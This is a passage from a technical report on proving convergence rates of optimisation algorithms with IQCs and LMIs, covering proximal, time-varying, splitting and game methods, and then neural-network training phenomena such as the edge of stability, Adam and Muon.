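prox(v) = the x that minimises h(x) + ‖x − v‖²/(2α).

For a constraint, this is the projection onto the permitted set, that is, the nearest permitted point. For |x|, it moves v towards zero by α and stops if it reaches zero. Proximal gradient descent alternates the two operations:

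xₖ₊₁ = prox(xₖ − α∇f(xₖ)).

Lessard and colleagues bring this into the feedback form by writing out the optimality condition for the minimum in prox:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − αuₖ − αvₖ.

Here uₖ = ∇f(xₖ), and vₖ is a subgradient of h at the new point xₖ₊₁, meaning the slope of a plane that touches the graph of h there and never rises above it. The loop now contains a second unknown block, whose slopes can be anything from 0 to infinity. Its sector constraint is

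(vₖ − v⋆)ᵀ(xₖ₊₁ − x⋆) ≥ 0.

At the minimiser, u⋆ and v⋆ sum to zero, though neither need be zero itself. For ½(x − 2)² + |x|, the minimiser is x = 1, where u⋆ = −1 and v⋆ = 1. The LMI gains one signal and one multiplier.

For proximal gradient descent, a proof by hand is short. Subtracting the update at the minimiser from the update at step k gives

(xₖ₊₁ − x⋆) + α(vₖ − v⋆) = (xₖ − x⋆) − α(uₖ − u⋆).

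The constraint makes the cross term nonnegative, so the squared length of the left side is at least ‖xₖ₊₁ − x⋆‖². The right side is an ordinary gradient step, and its length is at most ρ‖xₖ − x⋆‖ by the sector constraint for f, which also holds relative to a point where the gradient is nonzero. The method therefore has the same rate as without h.

Since h is a fixed convex function, its subgradients also satisfy the off-by-one constraint. With both blocks in the LMI, Lessard and colleagues found exactly the same rates for the proximal version of Nesterov's method as for the original. They conjectured in 2014 that every algorithm of this form with rate ρ has a proximal version that converges at the same rate.

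Li, Lestas and Nagahara (2025), in *First-Order Projected Algorithms With the Same Linear Convergence Rate Bounds*, give a partial answer for constrained problems. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Canonical Structure for Constructing Projected First-Order Algorithms With Delayed Feedback*, extend it to algorithms that receive gradients late. Both papers need a certificate with a purely quadratic energy, V = wᵀPw, that shrinks by a factor of ρ² at every step. The projected algorithm then moves from w to the permitted state w′ that minimises the squared distance (w′ − w)ᵀP(w′ − w).

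An example shows why the ordinary projection is not enough. Suppose the state is a position y and one memory variable s, the energy is V = y² − 1.8ys + s², and the constraint is y ≤ 1. At y = s = 2 the energy is 0.8. The ordinary projection moves y to 1 without changing s, which raises the energy to 1.4. This increase can cancel the progress of the step. The projection in the norm of P also moves s, to 1.1, and the energy falls to 0.23.

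The proof relies on a projection never increasing the distance between two points, when that distance is measured in the projection's own norm. The unconstrained step shrinks the P-distance to the solution by a factor of ρ, and the projection cannot increase it again. This adds little work, because the algorithm only projects y in the ordinary way and then shifts the memory variables by a fixed multiple of the distance y moved. The step size and momentum stay the same.

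Li, Lestas and Nagahara state that the off-by-one constraint satisfies the condition on the certificate, but the quadratic energy can rise at some steps under that constraint. An off-by-one certificate therefore does not establish the rate of their main example, a projected version of triple momentum. Li, Zhou and colleagues instead compare all the points in a window of recent steps, which can give inequalities that hold at every step.

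The paper's extension to delayed gradients has a gap. With a delay, the state also contains points that the algorithm has already computed. The proof projects onto states in which all these points are equal, but the algorithm changes only the newest one. In the example, changing only the newest point raised the energy from 0.8 to 1.4. So the result holds for constraints without delay, given a suitable energy. The paper leaves general proximal terms, which the conjecture also covers, to future work.

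### Convex functions that may be almost flat

If m = 0, no rate below 1 can hold for the whole class, because it contains parabolas with arbitrarily small curvature λ. As λ tends to zero, the loop matrix T tends to A, which has an eigenvalue of 1, so the rates on these parabolas get arbitrarily close to 1. The function value can still approach its minimum at a guaranteed speed, but as a power of 1/k instead of ρᵏ.

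A lack of strong convexity can be handled by adding a small quadratic term to the function. Using an idea of Elad Hazan's, Lessard and colleagues minimise f(x) + ε‖x‖²/(2R²) instead of f, where the algorithm starts at the origin and some minimiser of f lies within distance R of it. The new function has condition ratio 1 + LR²/ε, so the LMI applies. If the algorithm minimises the new function accurately enough, f ends up within ε of its minimum. The number of steps grows like (1/ε) log(1/ε) for gradient descent and like (1/√ε) log(1/ε) for Nesterov's method. Both bounds are a logarithmic factor worse than the best known ones.

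An energy whose weights grow over time avoids the logarithm. For gradient descent with α = 1/L, let

Vₖ = k(f(xₖ) − f⋆) + (L/2)‖xₖ − x⋆‖²,

where f⋆ is the minimum of f. If Vₖ never increases, the function value has to approach f⋆, because its weight keeps growing. Write g for ∇f(xₖ). Two inequalities are enough for the proof:

f(xₖ₊₁) ≤ f(xₖ) − ‖g‖²/(2L) by smoothness,

f(xₖ) − f⋆ ≤ gᵀ(xₖ − x⋆) by convexity.

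Expanding the squared distance after the step gives

(L/2)‖xₖ₊₁ − x⋆‖² = (L/2)‖xₖ − x⋆‖² − gᵀ(xₖ − x⋆) + ‖g‖²/(2L).

The change in energy is therefore

Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ = (k+1)(f(xₖ₊₁) − f(xₖ)) + (f(xₖ) − f⋆) − gᵀ(xₖ − x⋆) + ‖g‖²/(2L).

By smoothness, the first term is at most −(k+1)‖g‖²/(2L). By convexity, the second and third terms add up to at most zero. What remains is

Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ ≤ −k‖g‖²/(2L) ≤ 0.

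Hence k(f(xₖ) − f⋆) ≤ V₀ = LR²/2, where R is now the initial distance to x⋆, and

f(xₖ) − f⋆ ≤ LR²/(2k).

This is the textbook bound. The leftover term −k‖g‖²/(2L) also bounds the gradient norm. Because the norm never increases under this method, summing the term over the steps gives ‖∇f(xₖ)‖ ≤ √2·LR/k.

In the LMI, the multipliers of the two inequalities are k + 1 and 1. The condition now depends on k, so a solver can check it only for finitely many steps, and a proof for all k needs a formula like the one above. In *Analysis of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2018), Fazlyab, Ribeiro and colleagues search for energies of this kind, with a growing weight on the function value and a quadratic term that may also change with k. Hu and Lessard treat the same idea as energy dissipation, where inequalities such as the two above limit the energy each step can supply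 to the system.

For Nesterov's method, the weight can grow like k². The momentum must now change from step to step:

yₖ = xₖ + ((aₖ − 1)/aₖ₊₁)(xₖ − xₖ₋₁), xₖ₊₁ = yₖ − ∇f(yₖ)/L.

A suitable energy is Vₖ = Wₖ(f(xₖ) − f⋆) + (L/2)‖zₖ − x⋆‖², where zₖ = xₖ₋₁ + aₖ(xₖ − xₖ₋₁) is a point further along the direction of travel. Let each weight exceed the last by aₖ₊₁, so Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ + aₖ₊₁, starting from W₀ = 0. The same two kinds of inequality, now applied at yₖ, give

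Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ ≤ (aₖ₊₁² − Wₖ₊₁)‖∇f(yₖ)‖²/(2L).

The weights can therefore grow until aₖ₊₁² = Wₖ₊₁. This choice gives the weights 1, 2.62, 4.81 and so on, which are always at least (k+1)²/4, and the bound is

f(xₖ) − f⋆ ≤ 2LR²/(k+1)².

The table compares the three guarantees for a target of LR²/1000. In the first row, gradient descent uses its optimal step size for the modified function.

| Method and proof | Steps to bring f within LR²/1000 of its minimum |
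|---|---|
| Gradient descent with added curvature | 1,729 |
| Gradient descent, growing weight k | 500 |
| Nesterov, growing weight Wₖ | 44 |

### Objectives that change over time

A controller for a power grid may have to minimise a cost that changes with demand, so the minimiser moves between the algorithm's steps. *A Linear Parameter-Varying framework for the analysis of time-varying optimization algorithms* (Jakob and Iannelli, 2025) models this with a parameter θₖ that the algorithm can measure at step k but cannot predict. The objective, the bounds m and L and the algorithm's matrices may all depend on θₖ. Control engineers call such a system linear parameter-varying, because it is linear in the state but its matrices depend on a measured signal.

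The energy matrix P can now depend on θ as well. Let e be the distance of the state from its current resting point, and let θ₊ be the next value of the parameter. The LMI guarantees that

‖A(θ)e + B(θ)(u − u⋆)‖ in the norm of P(θ₊) ≤ ρ‖e‖ in the norm of P(θ),

for every θ and every change in θ that the assumed limits on its speed allow. This is usually an infinite family of LMIs. The common practice is to check them on a grid of values, which proves nothing about the values in between.

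After each step the resting point ξ⋆ moves, and by the triangle inequality this adds at most the length of the move to the error. Repeating the argument gives the tracking bound

‖ξₖ − ξₖ⋆‖ ≤ c ρᵏ‖ξ₀ − ξ₀⋆‖ + c Σ ρᵏ⁻ᵗ‖ξₜ⋆ − ξₜ₋₁⋆‖, with the sum over t from 1 to k.

The constant c corresponds to √cond(P). If the resting point moves by at most δ per step, the error eventually stays below about cδ/(1 − ρ). For gradient descent with m = 1, L = 10 and α = 2/11, the rate ρ is 9/11 and c = 1, so the error settles at 5.5δ or less. The error reaches this bound when the objective is a parabola of curvature 1 moving at constant speed.

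The bound depends only on how far the minimiser moves. Some momentum methods cannot have such a guarantee. Heavy-ball, for example, can diverge when the slope of the gradient alternates between 1 and 25, even though the minimiser never moves. A useful bound for such a method must also depend on how much the rest of the function changes.

Jakob and Iannelli introduce variational IQCs for functions that change between steps. With such functions, the q terms in the proof of the off-by-one constraint no longer cancel, and each change leaves a remainder. The running total can then be negative, but the sum of the remainders bounds how negative it can be. If the function stays the same, the variational constraint reduces to the ordinary one.

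Jakob and Iannelli (2025), in *Online Convex Optimization and Integral Quadratic Constraints*, apply both kinds of constraint to online optimisation, where an algorithm must choose xₜ before it learns fₜ. The measure of success is the dynamic regret, the sum of fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(xₜ⋆) over T rounds. Gradient descent with α = 1/L again allows a proof by hand. Suppose that each fₜ has an unconstrained minimiser xₜ⋆, and that all the iterates and minimisers lie in a region of diameter R. One step gives

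‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ⋆‖² ≤ ‖xₜ − xₜ⋆‖² − (2/L)(fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(xₜ⋆)).

Replacing xₜ⋆ by xₜ₊₁⋆ on the left adds at most 3R‖xₜ⋆ − xₜ₊₁⋆‖. Summing over the rounds then yields

regret ≤ (L/2)(R² + 3R × path length),

where the path length is the total distance that the minimiser travels. If the path grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round tends to zero.

For other algorithms, solving an LMI gives the energy and the factor in front of the bound. In Jakob and Iannelli's computations, this factor grows roughly in proportion to κ. An accelerated method for constrained problems has the smallest factor of the algorithms they compare, and taking ten gradient steps per round gives a better bound than taking fewer. For an online version of Nesterov's method, the LMI has no solution beyond κ ≈ 8.5, because it uses only constraints that hold at each step separately. Variational IQCs extend the guarantee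 to larger κ but add a term that measures how much the function values change. They also change the ranking of the algorithms, so neither set of bounds shows which algorithm is best.

For the second bound, Jakob and Iannelli define the change from one function to the next as the largest difference in value anywhere in the permitted set. This can be infinite if the set is unbounded, although they present the bound as needing no boundedness assumption. For example, two parabolas with equal curvature but different minimisers differ by a sloping line, which grows without limit. Multiplying every function by 10 also multiplies the left side of the printed constraint by 100 but the right side only by 10, so the constraint is missing a factor such as L − m. Correcting this would change the constants in the regret bound and the computed comparison.

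*Convex Synthesis of First-Order Methods for Time-Varying Smooth Strongly Convex Optimization* takes up the design of algorithms for changing objectives.

### Splitting methods and games

The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) minimises f(x) + h(z) subject to a linear constraint Ax + Bz = c. Each iteration minimises over x, then over z, and then updates a multiplier using the remaining violation of the constraint. In feedback form, the gradient of f and the subgradient of h are two unknown blocks, as in proximal gradient descent, but both are evaluated at points that the algorithm is still computing. For f in S(m, L) and invertible A, Nishihara, Lessard and colleagues (2015) prove in *A General Analysis of the Convergence of ADMM* that the best penalty parameter gives a rate of 1 − 1/(2√κ) for large κ, where κ is now L/m times the square of A's condition number. The rate depends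 on √κ even though ADMM has no momentum, because each iteration solves whole subproblems instead of using one gradient. The bound overstates the worst-case number of iterations by a factor of about two at most, since with h = 0, the constraint x = z, f(x) = mx²/2 and a penalty of √(mL), the error is multiplied by √κ/(√κ+1) per iteration.

In a smooth game, each player minimises a cost that also depends on the other players' choices. The algorithm follows the vector F of the players' own gradients, which in general is not the gradient of any single function, so the off-by-one constraint is not available, as with the rotated map in the section on constraints. If F is strongly monotone, so that (F(x) − F(y))ᵀ(x − y) ≥ m‖x − y‖², and changes by at most L times the distance moved, a gradient step multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − 2αm + α²L². The best step size, m/L², gives the rate √(1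 − 1/κ²). At κ = 100, each decimal digit takes about 46,000 steps, compared with 115 for minimisation, and the method really is this slow on games whose gradients mostly rotate around the solution. *A Unified Analysis of First-Order Methods for Smooth Games via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2021) recovers this rate and analyses faster methods. With negative momentum, which pulls each step back towards the previous point, the number of steps grows like κ^1.5 instead of κ². The optimistic gradient method, which extrapolates from the last two gradients, reduces this to κ.

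## What do these methods say about training neural networks?

Training a neural network means minimising a loss f, the average error over the training examples, as a function of the network's weights. There may be billions of weights, but this alone is not an obstacle because the LMI does not grow with the number of variables. These methods are hard to apply because the loss is not convex, no fixed L bounds its curvature, and the most popular optimisers are not linear systems. Sampling the data also adds the noise floor described in an earlier section.

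### Slopes below zero

Suppose the slope of the gradient can be anything between m and L, with m negative. The class of allowed functions then includes f(x) = ½mx², a parabola that opens downwards. On this function, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the stationary point by 1 − αm, which is above 1 for every step size α. With m = −1 and α = 0.1, the distance grows by 10% per step.

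Every fixed linear algorithm that converges on one upward parabola diverges on every downward one, even if it uses momentum or longer memory. When the gradient has slope λ, the eigenvalues of the loop are the roots of pλ(z) = D(z) − λN(z). Every convergent algorithm has a pole at 1, so D(1) = 0 and pλ(1) = −λN(1). If the algorithm converges for some positive λ, pλ has no real root at or above 1. Since pλ(z) is positive for large z, pλ(1) must also be positive, so N(1) is negative. For any negative λ, pλ(1) is then negative, which forces a real root above 1 and makes the algorithm diverge.

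Admitting only functions that have a minimum does not rescue the certificate. Such a function can have other stationary points, and an algorithm that starts at rest on one of them never moves. What remains provable is that gradients become small. If f is bounded below by f⋆ and its slopes lie between −L and L, then

f(x − αg) ≤ f(x) − α(1 − αL/2)‖g‖², with g = ∇f(x).

Summing this over N steps with α = 1/L shows that the smallest squared gradient norm is at most 2L(f(x₀) − f⋆)/N. *Exact worst-case convergence rates of gradient descent* (2024) uses performance estimation to sharpen such bounds for constant steps below 2/L. These guarantees still require a value for L, and they are much weaker than a rate of convergence to the minimum, because a small gradient may occur at a saddle point or a poor local minimum.

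### Curvature that rises to the stability limit

The experiments in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* cast doubt on any such L. They use the full training set for each gradient, which removes sampling noise, and track the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the second-derivative matrix at the current weights. One network has two hidden layers of 200 units and classifies 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With α = 0.01, the sharpness climbs until it reaches 2/α = 200. The weights then start to oscillate along the direction of greatest curvature, and after about 215 steps the loss jumps.

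This run would diverge on a parabola. Instead, the sharpness stays at or just above 200, and the loss rises and falls from step to step but decreases over long stretches. The same pattern appeared in eleven networks trained on the CIFAR-10 subset, a Transformer trained on text, and three standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10.

When the curvature L is 2/α, the guaranteed decrease α(1 − αL/2) is zero and the certified rate |1 − αL| is 1. Training therefore spends most of its time where the certificate doesn't guarantee any progress.

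A designer who uses a certificate starts from L and picks α, but in these experiments the step size determined the curvature. When the researchers cut α from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and kept rising until the run was back at the edge.

Training with steps small enough to stay below the limit is possible but very slow. When the researchers followed the path of infinitely small steps for a VGG image network with batch normalisation (a layer that rescales signals inside the network), the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the limit throughout would require a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With α = 0.16, whose limit is a sharpness of 12.5, training took 329 steps.

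There are exceptions. With the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use, the sharpness typically drops at the end of training. It rises less in very wide networks and on easy tasks. With minibatches, the sharpness does not settle at a predictable value, although larger steps and smaller batches lead training to flatter regions.

### Why the weights do not diverge

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, found the reason in the third-order term of the Taylor expansion, which quadratic models leave out. If the sharpness is s and the weights are displaced by p along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, the gradient contains the usual term proportional to sp, which drives the oscillation, and also the term ½p²∇s. A gradient descent step on f therefore also moves the weights down the gradient of the sharpness, by an amount proportional to p².

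A function of two weights shows the whole cycle:

f(x, y) = ½yx² − y.

Its curvature along x is y, and the second term rewards a larger y, so descending makes the function sharper. Gradient descent gives

xₖ₊₁ = (1 − αyₖ)xₖ, yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + α(1 − xₖ²/2).

With α = 0.01, the limit is y = 200. If x = 0.01 when y reaches the limit, y continues to rise for about 300 steps, to about 203, while x flips sign at every step and |x| slowly grows. Once |x| exceeds √2, y starts to fall. The oscillation in x peaks at a magnitude of about 5 as y falls back past 200. Then y drops to about 197, |x| shrinks again, and the cycle restarts.

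In a real network, the balance is at p² = 2a/b, where a = −∇f·∇s measures how fast descent raises the sharpness and b = ‖∇s‖². The weights still make progress in all the other directions. Damian and colleagues prove that gradient descent stays close to projected gradient descent, which minimises f while a projection keeps the sharpness at or below 2/α. The proof's main assumptions are that only one eigenvalue is at the limit and that the sharpness would otherwise keep rising. Why the sharpness rises in neural networks remains unexplained.

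### Averaging out the oscillation

In practice several eigenvalues often reach the limit, and the oscillations along their eigenvectors then interact, often chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, give up on the individual steps and describe their average. In the example above, y adds up the differences 1 − x²/2, so over a full cycle the average of x² must be exactly 2, whatever the oscillation looks like. Otherwise the sharpness would drift away. The same argument in a network with one eigenvalue at the limit gives the central flow

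dx/dt = −α(∇f + ½σ²∇s), with σ² = 2a/b,

where x is now the vector of averaged weights and σ² is the average squared oscillation. With this σ², the second term cancels exactly the part of −∇f that would raise the sharpness. The loss along the flow falls at the rate α times the squared length of what is left of the gradient, so it never increases. The loss is thus a Lyapunov function for the averaged path, although it is not one for the actual weights.

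The derivation is informal, and the evidence for it is experimental. On a vision Transformer trained with α = 0.01 on part of CIFAR-10, the sharpness reached 200 at around step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached the same value about 700 steps later. The central flow stayed close to the weights throughout, whereas the path of infinitely small steps drifted far from them. σ² also matched the measured size of the oscillation. Cohen and colleagues report similar accuracy for other architectures, but only with full-batch gradients.

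Three papers from 2026 refine this picture. *Rod Flow* models the phase after the initial turbulence, when the sharpness stays at 2/α and the gradient norm is smooth. *Edge Flow* is a continuous-time model that also reproduces the loss spikes and the swings in sharpness, which the central flow averages away. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* derives the threshold from a function of two successive points. Setting this function's gradient with respect to one point to zero gives the gradient descent update, and subtracting consecutive updates gives a recursion whose stability limit is 2/α.

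### Adam's gain depends on past gradients

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, is among the most widely used optimisers for neural networks. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

mₖ₊₁ = βmₖ + (1−β)gₖ,

vₖ₊₁ = β₂vₖ + (1−β₂)gₖ²,

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − αmₖ₊₁/(√vₖ₊₁ + ε).

The first line is a linear filter, as in the heavy-ball method. The last line multiplies the filter's output by a gain of α/(√v + ε), which depends on all past gradients. If ε is negligible, doubling every gradient leaves the steps unchanged, whereas in a linear system it would double them. Adam therefore has no fixed matrices A, B and C and no transfer function.

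Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, treat the gain as a second feedback loop. It is easiest to see without momentum, where Adam becomes a method known as RMSProp. On f(x) = ½λx²,

xₖ₊₁ = (1 − w)xₖ, with w = αλ/(√vₖ₊₁ + ε).

If w is below 2, x shrinks, so the gradients shrink, v decays and w rises. If w is above 2, x grows, v grows and w falls. Fong and Yang prove that, for any given margin, w cannot stay further than that from 2 on either side, and they bound the number of steps it can spend there. Gradient descent has no such mechanism on a parabola, because its gain and the curvature are both fixed.

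This feedback rules out a convergence rate. If x tended to zero, v would too, and w would approach αλ/ε. With the common values α = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, that limit is 100,000λ, far above 2 for any ordinary curvature, so x would grow again. With ε near zero, x can alternate forever between α/2 and −α/2 under RMSProp, and between α/38 and −α/38 under Adam with β = 0.9.

With momentum, the theorem only partly holds. For β = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, w, rescaled to keep the limit at 2, cannot remain below about 1.991. But on special trajectories it stays above 2 while x shrinks at every step. If β₂ is too small compared with β², Adam can also follow cycles of period four on which w never reaches 2.

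Other proofs cover special cases. *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials* (2026) writes Adam in state-space form and analyses xᵏ/k. The loss spikes for k = 2, but Adam can converge exponentially on the flatter functions with k > 2. *Sharp higher order convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (2025) proves that RMSProp converges locally at the same exponential rate as gradient descent. This is consistent with the cycle, because when α is small enough compared with ε, the gain near the minimum settles at a stable α/ε. *Asymptotic stability properties and a priori bounds for Adam* (2025) shows that Adam's iterates stay bounded on a simple class of strongly convex quadratic problems with random data, and describes boundedness in general as an open problem. For problems that change over time, *Analysis of Adam Algorithms for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026)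 obtains performance bounds from a Lyapunov function that combines both running averages. Like the one Fong and Yang use for momentum, this function is constructed specifically for Adam rather than derived from a general-purpose LMI.

### Muon

Muon treats the weights of each layer as a matrix. It computes a momentum matrix M much as Nesterov's method does, then replaces it with an approximately orthogonal one. If M has singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, exact orthogonalisation would give UVᵀ, which sets every singular value to 1. For a 1 × 1 matrix, UVᵀ is the sign of M. Muon with step size α = 0.1 and no momentum therefore moves x by exactly 0.1 at each step on f(x) = ½x², and can alternate between 0.05 and −0.05 forever.

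The methods in this report's earlier sections partly apply to orthogonalisation, because UVᵀ is the gradient of a convex function of M, the sum of M's singular values. Orthogonalisation therefore satisfies IQCs and could enter the loop as a second uncertain block. But no certificate can prove a linear rate for steps that do not shrink near the minimum.

The available proofs use other arguments. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) covers four variants of Muon, with and without Nesterov momentum and weight decay. *On MUON optimization* (2026) covers non-convergence and error estimates, and one of its bounds contains a term proportional to the square root of the step size, consistent with the example. For functions with kinks, *Nonsmooth Optimization via Orthogonalized Momentum* (2026) proves that Muon can fail even though its iterates stay bounded, and traces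 the failure to the fixed momentum parameter, not to orthogonalisation. On smooth strongly convex problems, *Insights on Muon from Simple Quadratics* (2026) finds that Muon has no advantage in how the number of steps grows as the target error shrinks.

### Predicting where the sharpness settles

The linear theory does keep one clear use. Near any given set of weights the loss is almost quadratic, and the stability limit of the linear loop on that quadratic predicts where the sharpness stops rising. Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, derive the limit from the frequency response of the optimiser. They write the update as xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − αdₖ, where dₖ is the output of a filter Q(z) that receives the gradients. On a parabola with slope λ, the loop's eigenvalues solve

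z − 1 + αλQ(z) = 0.

As λ grows from zero, an eigenvalue first leaves the unit circle at a frequency where (1 − z)/Q(z) is real and positive. The smallest such value of this ratio is the limit on αλ. For gradient descent, heavy-ball and Nesterov's method, the eigenvalue exits at z = −1, which corresponds to an oscillation that changes sign at every step, and the limits match those already derived for quadratics. With other filters it can exit elsewhere, such as at 60° for gradient descent with gradients that arrive one step late.

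*Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) analyses Adam by holding v, the running average of squared gradients, at its current value. Adam then becomes heavy-ball with a separate fixed step size for each weight. The relevant sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the second-derivative matrix after each row is divided by that weight's √v + ε.

| Optimiser | Predicted sharpness | For α = 0.01, β = 0.9 |
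|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2/α | 200 |
| Heavy-ball | 2(1+β)/α | 380 |
| Nesterov | 2(1+β)/((1+2β)α) | 136 |
| Adam, scaling held fixed | 2(1+β)/((1−β)α), after rescaling | 3,800 |

The 2021 experiments confirmed the two momentum limits at several values of β. In the 2022 experiments, the rescaled sharpness was near Adam's limit, 38/α for β = 0.9, in a fully connected network, a convolutional network and two wide residual networks. The rescaled sharpness also settled at or just above the predicted value for eight adaptive methods, including Adam variants, RMSProp and AdaGrad. At extremely small step sizes, it sometimes stopped below that value.

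The ordinary sharpness usually kept rising, because v adapts to shorten the steps where the curvature is high. Adam can therefore enter regions that gradient descent leaves because it becomes unstable there. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) starts its study of Adam's stability from the same limit, and *Taming Curvature* (2026) uses the limit to keep Transformer training stable.

Lee and Lee measured larger deviations. They trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with thirteen full-batch optimisers and divided the observed sharpness by the predicted value. The median ratio was 0.95 for heavy-ball and 0.96 for Adam. For plain gradient descent, the ratio rose with the step size, from 0.90 to 1.62 over five settings. For AdaGrad, which divides by the accumulated squares of all past gradients, it rose from 1.42 at α = 0.01 to 21.07 at α = 0.1.

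Their explanation is that the limit applies to the direction of greatest curvature, while the actual steps may mostly point elsewhere. Fong and Yang reached a similar conclusion about Adam. In their tests, which included residual networks, vision Transformers and the language model GPT-2 medium, the curvature along the rescaled gradient stayed near the limit even when the largest eigenvalue was far above it. Successive gradients also repeatedly pointed in nearly opposite directions, as expected from an oscillation that flips at every step.

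Lee and Lee propose a replacement for the old ratio. Let A be the inner product of the gradient with the update direction. A step changes the loss by −αA(1 − ζ), where ζ measures how much curvature along the step reduces progress. The median of ζ stayed at or below about 1 for all the optimisers. But when A is positive, ζ is below 1 exactly when the step reduces the loss, so this result partly restates that training makes progress. The old limit has the advantage that one can calculate it from the optimiser's parameters before training. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) returns to the ordinary largest eigenvalue and reports that the frequency-response limit does govern where that eigenvalue settles.

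### Do training losses satisfy a one-point condition?

The sector constraint compares each gradient only with the minimiser, so rates that rest on it also hold for some non-convex functions. Guille-Escuret, Goujaud and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Descent Is Optimal Under Lower Restricted Secant Inequality*, study a slightly weaker pair of conditions of this kind:

∇f(x)ᵀ(x − x⋆) ≥ m‖x − x⋆‖² and ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x − x⋆‖.

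The best guaranteed rate of gradient descent is √(1 − 1/κ²), the same as for the smooth games in the previous section. The conditions allow the gradient to point almost at right angles to the direction of the minimiser, since the cosine of the angle only has to be at least 1/κ.

Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues measured this cosine in real training runs in *No Wrong Turns* (2023). Nobody knows the minimiser of a large network's loss, so they trained each network once, took the final weights as x⋆, and repeated the run identically to record the minibatch gradients. If the cosine is c and the step size is the best one for that step, the step multiplies the distance to x⋆ by √(1 − c²). The last column converts a typical or minimum cosine into a number of steps.

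| Network and data | Measured cosine | Steps per decimal digit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | mostly 0.0075 to 0.02, never negative | 46,000 at 0.01 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | above 0.0018 for most of training, rarely negative | 1.4 million at 0.0018 |
| Transformer, WikiText-2 | above 0.05 after the second epoch | 1,800 at 0.05 |

So the condition holds along most of these paths, but it guarantees only slow convergence. For ImageNet, with a little over 5,000 minibatches per pass through the data, it can take up to 280 passes to guarantee one more digit of accuracy. The sector constraint would need κ of at least 40,000 to allow a cosine of 0.01, and would then give the same rate.

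The choice of x⋆ also makes a positive cosine easy to obtain, so positive values alone are little evidence that the loss has a simple shape. With plain gradient steps of constant size α, the vector from the final weights to the current ones is α times the sum of the current gradient and all later ones. Even if these gradients were independent random vectors of equal length in a very high-dimensional space, the cosine between the current gradient and this vector would be about 1/√n with n steps left. For n = 10,000 that is 0.01, in the middle of the range for CIFAR-10. However, a random walk would not explain why the measured cosine stays so stable, because the cosine for a random walk would double by the time three quarters of the steps were over.

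In their 2022 paper, Guille-Escuret and colleagues had already checked that the gradients from a ResNet-18 run fit some function in their class. This test is easy to pass because the interpolation conditions apply to each point separately, so some m and L satisfy them whenever all the cosines are positive and the points are distinct.

### Learned optimisers that must converge

Researchers can also train an optimiser, by adjusting its update rule until it performs well on a set of sample problems. Such rules often work well on similar problems but may diverge on others. Martin, in *Learning to optimize with convergence guarantees*, restricts the search to rules of the form

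xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − α∇f(xₖ) + vₖ, with α < 1/L,

where a trainable system produces the corrections vₖ and guarantees that their squares have a finite sum. The function may be non-convex, provided it is bounded below and its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. A short calculation shows why this suffices. Smoothness and α < 1/L give

f(xₖ₊₁) ≤ f(xₖ) − (α/2)‖∇f(xₖ)‖² + ‖vₖ‖²/(2α).

Summing over all steps bounds the total of the squared gradients, so the gradients tend to zero. Conversely, if a rule's steps and gradients both have finite sums of squares, then so does the sequence formed by adding α∇f(xₖ) to each step, and this sequence can serve as vₖ. The restriction therefore excludes no algorithm that converges in this sense.

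Martin trained such a rule on tanh networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and compared its loss curves over 300 steps with those of tuned Adam, RMSProp, Nesterov and stochastic gradient descent. The rule also worked on sigmoid and ReLU networks, though it was trained only on tanh networks. ReLU is not differentiable at zero, so a network that uses it may not satisfy the theorem's smoothness assumption.

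The theorem by itself puts no useful limit on the loss after 300 steps, because any finite sequence of corrections has a finite sum of squares. It also requires α < 1/L. For the VGG network, that would mean a step size below 0.00045 along the path that infinitely small steps would follow, although 0.16 worked in practice.

### Do worst-case comparisons help in practice?

A defender of these methods can reply that worst-case analysis is meant for comparing and tuning algorithms, and need not predict any particular run. An algorithm with a better guarantee might still tend to do better on losses outside the class that the analysis assumes.

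The evidence suggests that worst-case analysis is a poor guide to tuning plain gradient descent on neural networks. For smooth functions, the analysis often recommends α = 1/L, and a natural way to apply this to a network is to measure the sharpness at every step and use its inverse. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, this rule performed clearly worse than a constant step equal to the inverse of the initial sharpness. The adaptive step kept shrinking as the sharpness grew, while the constant step did better even though it often raised the loss.

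A worst-case analysis with a fixed L treats the curvature as given, so it also misses how the step size changes the curvature. The central flow for RMSProp with a single step size for all weights shows this effect. At the edge, RMSProp's actual step size averages 2/s, the largest stable value, whatever the nominal step size α. A larger α instead strengthens the pull towards flatter regions. This often slows progress at first but speeds it up later, when the lower curvature permits longer steps.

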